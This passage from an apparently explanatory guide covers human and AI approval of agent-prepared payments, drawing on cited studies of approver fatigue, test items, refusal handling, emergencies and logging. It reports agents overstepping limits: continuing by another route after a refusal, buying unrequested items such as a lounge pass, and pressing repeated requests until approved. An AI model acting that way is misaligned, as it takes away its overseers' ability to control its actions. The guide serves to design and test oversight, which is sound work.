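Reducing the number of requests comes first because it makes the other remedies practical. Limiting repeated requests stops an agent from asking until somebody gives in, but in simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, these limits didn't compensate for a careless approver.

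Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving long runs of approvals a second look. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotation, and choosing overseers with the expertise to judge the work. Rotation conflicts with expertise if it brings in people who don't know the suppliers, so a treasury can rotate among three or four people who do. Neither source includes a test of whether rotation catches more mistakes.

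Cymek notes that people tend to miss targets they seldom see, and that airports counter this by inserting fake threats into baggage scans. A security officer could test payment approvers in the same way by adding a request with one wrong detail, such as a changed account number. The executor has to mark the request as a test in its own records and refuse to send the payment even if the approver accepts it, because approval would give it a valid signature. The approver learns the result straight after answering. Staff should know that tests take place, and managers should use the results to improve the cards and the workload before they blame anyone.

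Judging one approver takes many tests. An approver who catches all of 20 test items could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. After 60 items without a miss, the upper bound is about 5%. At one test per working day, 60 tests take about three months.

An AI first reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It did worse on real actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The reviewer isn't shown the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. Anthropic says this review doesn't replace careful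 human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

For payments, the AI reviewer should be able to refuse a request or send it to a person, but never to approve one that the rules reserve for people. Cymek's second experiment is also a reason to leave "no problems found" off the card, since an approver who sees it might read less.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three arrangements. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

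| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI model decides which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The AI model removed almost half of the prompts with little apparent loss of protection. The standing rules did worst, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask me" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want the lounge pass. Yan also recruited some participants only for the standing-rules group, so the groups weren't fully randomised. The lesson for companies is to have treasury staff set the limits in advance, while looking at last quarter's payments.

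### Refusals, silence and expiry

A refusal has to bind the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner refused several requests, only for the agent to continue by another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. The approval device can offer three kinds of refusal, and the executor enforces whichever the approver chooses:

- Correct it. The agent may submit one new record, and the card highlights what changed.
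- Don't do it. The executor rejects every further request for this invoice, including requests from other agents, until a person lifts the block.
- Stop the agent. The executor cancels the agent's pass and someone investigates.

Refusing should take no more effort than approving, and the manager can explain a refusal later. If the device requires a written explanation for every refusal but only a fingerprint for an approval, a busy manager has a reason to approve.

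Silence must never count as approval. If nobody answers within, say, four working hours, the executor sends the request to a deputy named in advance. The deputy needs her own device and the same authority as the approver, and must not have instructed the agent. An approver going on holiday sets the dates of her absence beforehand and doesn't lend anyone her device.

An unanswered request should expire before its facts are out of date. Two working days is reasonable for a supplier payment. After a request expires, the agent has to submit a new record, and the executor repeats the name check and recalculates the totals. Stripe logs expired requests separately from refused ones. Other companies should do the same, because a rise in expired requests usually means there are too few approvers and isn't evidence of bad payments.

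### Emergencies

Sometimes a payment can't wait and the usual approvers are out of reach. Without a planned procedure, somebody will share a password or borrow a device. There seems to be no published evidence on how well emergency procedures work for agent-prepared actions, so the following is a cautious design, again with invented limits:

1. A person declares the emergency and records what would happen if the company waited. An agent can't declare one.
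2. Two people from a list drawn up in advance approve the exact record on their own devices. At least one of them had no part in the request.
3. The executor applies a separate limit, such as €50,000 per emergency, and pays only accounts the company has paid before.
4. It immediately notifies the finance director and the internal auditor.
5. The emergency permission ends after four hours or one payment, whichever comes first.
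6. By the end of the next working day, someone who took no part checks the payment against its documents and asks whether the normal procedure could have coped. Until then, the same two people can't approve another emergency payment.

Fraudsters often claim urgency, so the restriction to known accounts matters most. It would have blocked the transfers in the Arup case if the five accounts were new to the company. The company should accept that the restriction will occasionally delay a genuine payment to a new supplier.

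One person acting alone should be able to freeze all outgoing payments or cancel an agent's pass at any hour, because these actions only stop something and a mistaken freeze is easy to lift.

The company should run drills twice a year, at least once outside office hours. In one drill, the usual approver is unavailable and the team must use the emergency procedure to send €1 to the company's own second account. In another, somebody reports a lost device, and the security team times how long the executor takes to reject its key. The payment drill fails if nobody does the later review, even if the payment arrives.

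### What to log and measure

For each request, the executor should log the action record, the rule that applied, who instructed the agent and the exact card. It should also log when the request arrived, when the approver opened it and when she answered, along with her answer, the signature and the outcome. Neither the agent nor the approvers should be able to edit the log.

| Measure | How to calculate it | When to investigate |
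|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Refusals divided by answers, for each approver and type of action | It changes suddenly, or is near zero while test items get through |
| Decision time | From opening the card to answering | Many answers come faster than anyone could read the card |
| Test items caught | Refused test items divided by all test items | Approvers miss the same kind of change repeatedly |
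| Emergency use | Number, amount and share reviewed on time | The same reason keeps coming up |
| Losses from approved actions | Money lost, with automatic and emergency payments counted separately | The card showed the wrong detail and the approver still agreed |

Decision time has to be measured from when the approver opens the card. In Yu and colleagues' data, the typical wait between an agent submitting code and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers commented less. The longer wait probably reflects a backlog. If someone approves a payment to a new payee two seconds after opening the card, that is strong evidence that nobody read the full account number, though even a long time with the card open doesn't prove that somebody did.

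Managers often worry when the refusal rate is close to zero. Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The rejected plans show that people are willing to say no, though plans may also give them more to disagree with.

A near-zero refusal rate can be appropriate. Suppose an approver answers 24 requests on each of 250 working days, or 6,000 a year, and one in 1,000 is wrong. A perfect approver would refuse about six a year, and none in about 60% of months. One month without refusals therefore isn't enough to distinguish her from someone who approves everything without reading the card.

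A whole year without a refusal is more informative. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect approver would have less than a 1% chance of approving all 6,000. Either fewer requests are wrong than the company thought, or the approver isn't catching the bad ones. Test items can show which. If she catches nearly all of them, the company can consider making the most routine payments automatic. If she misses many, it should cut her workload and improve the card before it relies on her approval again.

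The refusal rate also doesn't measure everything approval achieves. An employee may never attempt a false payment because a colleague would have to sign it, and a clerk may correct a draft before submitting it. Neither is recorded as a refusal, so a low refusal rate alone doesn't justify removing the approval step.
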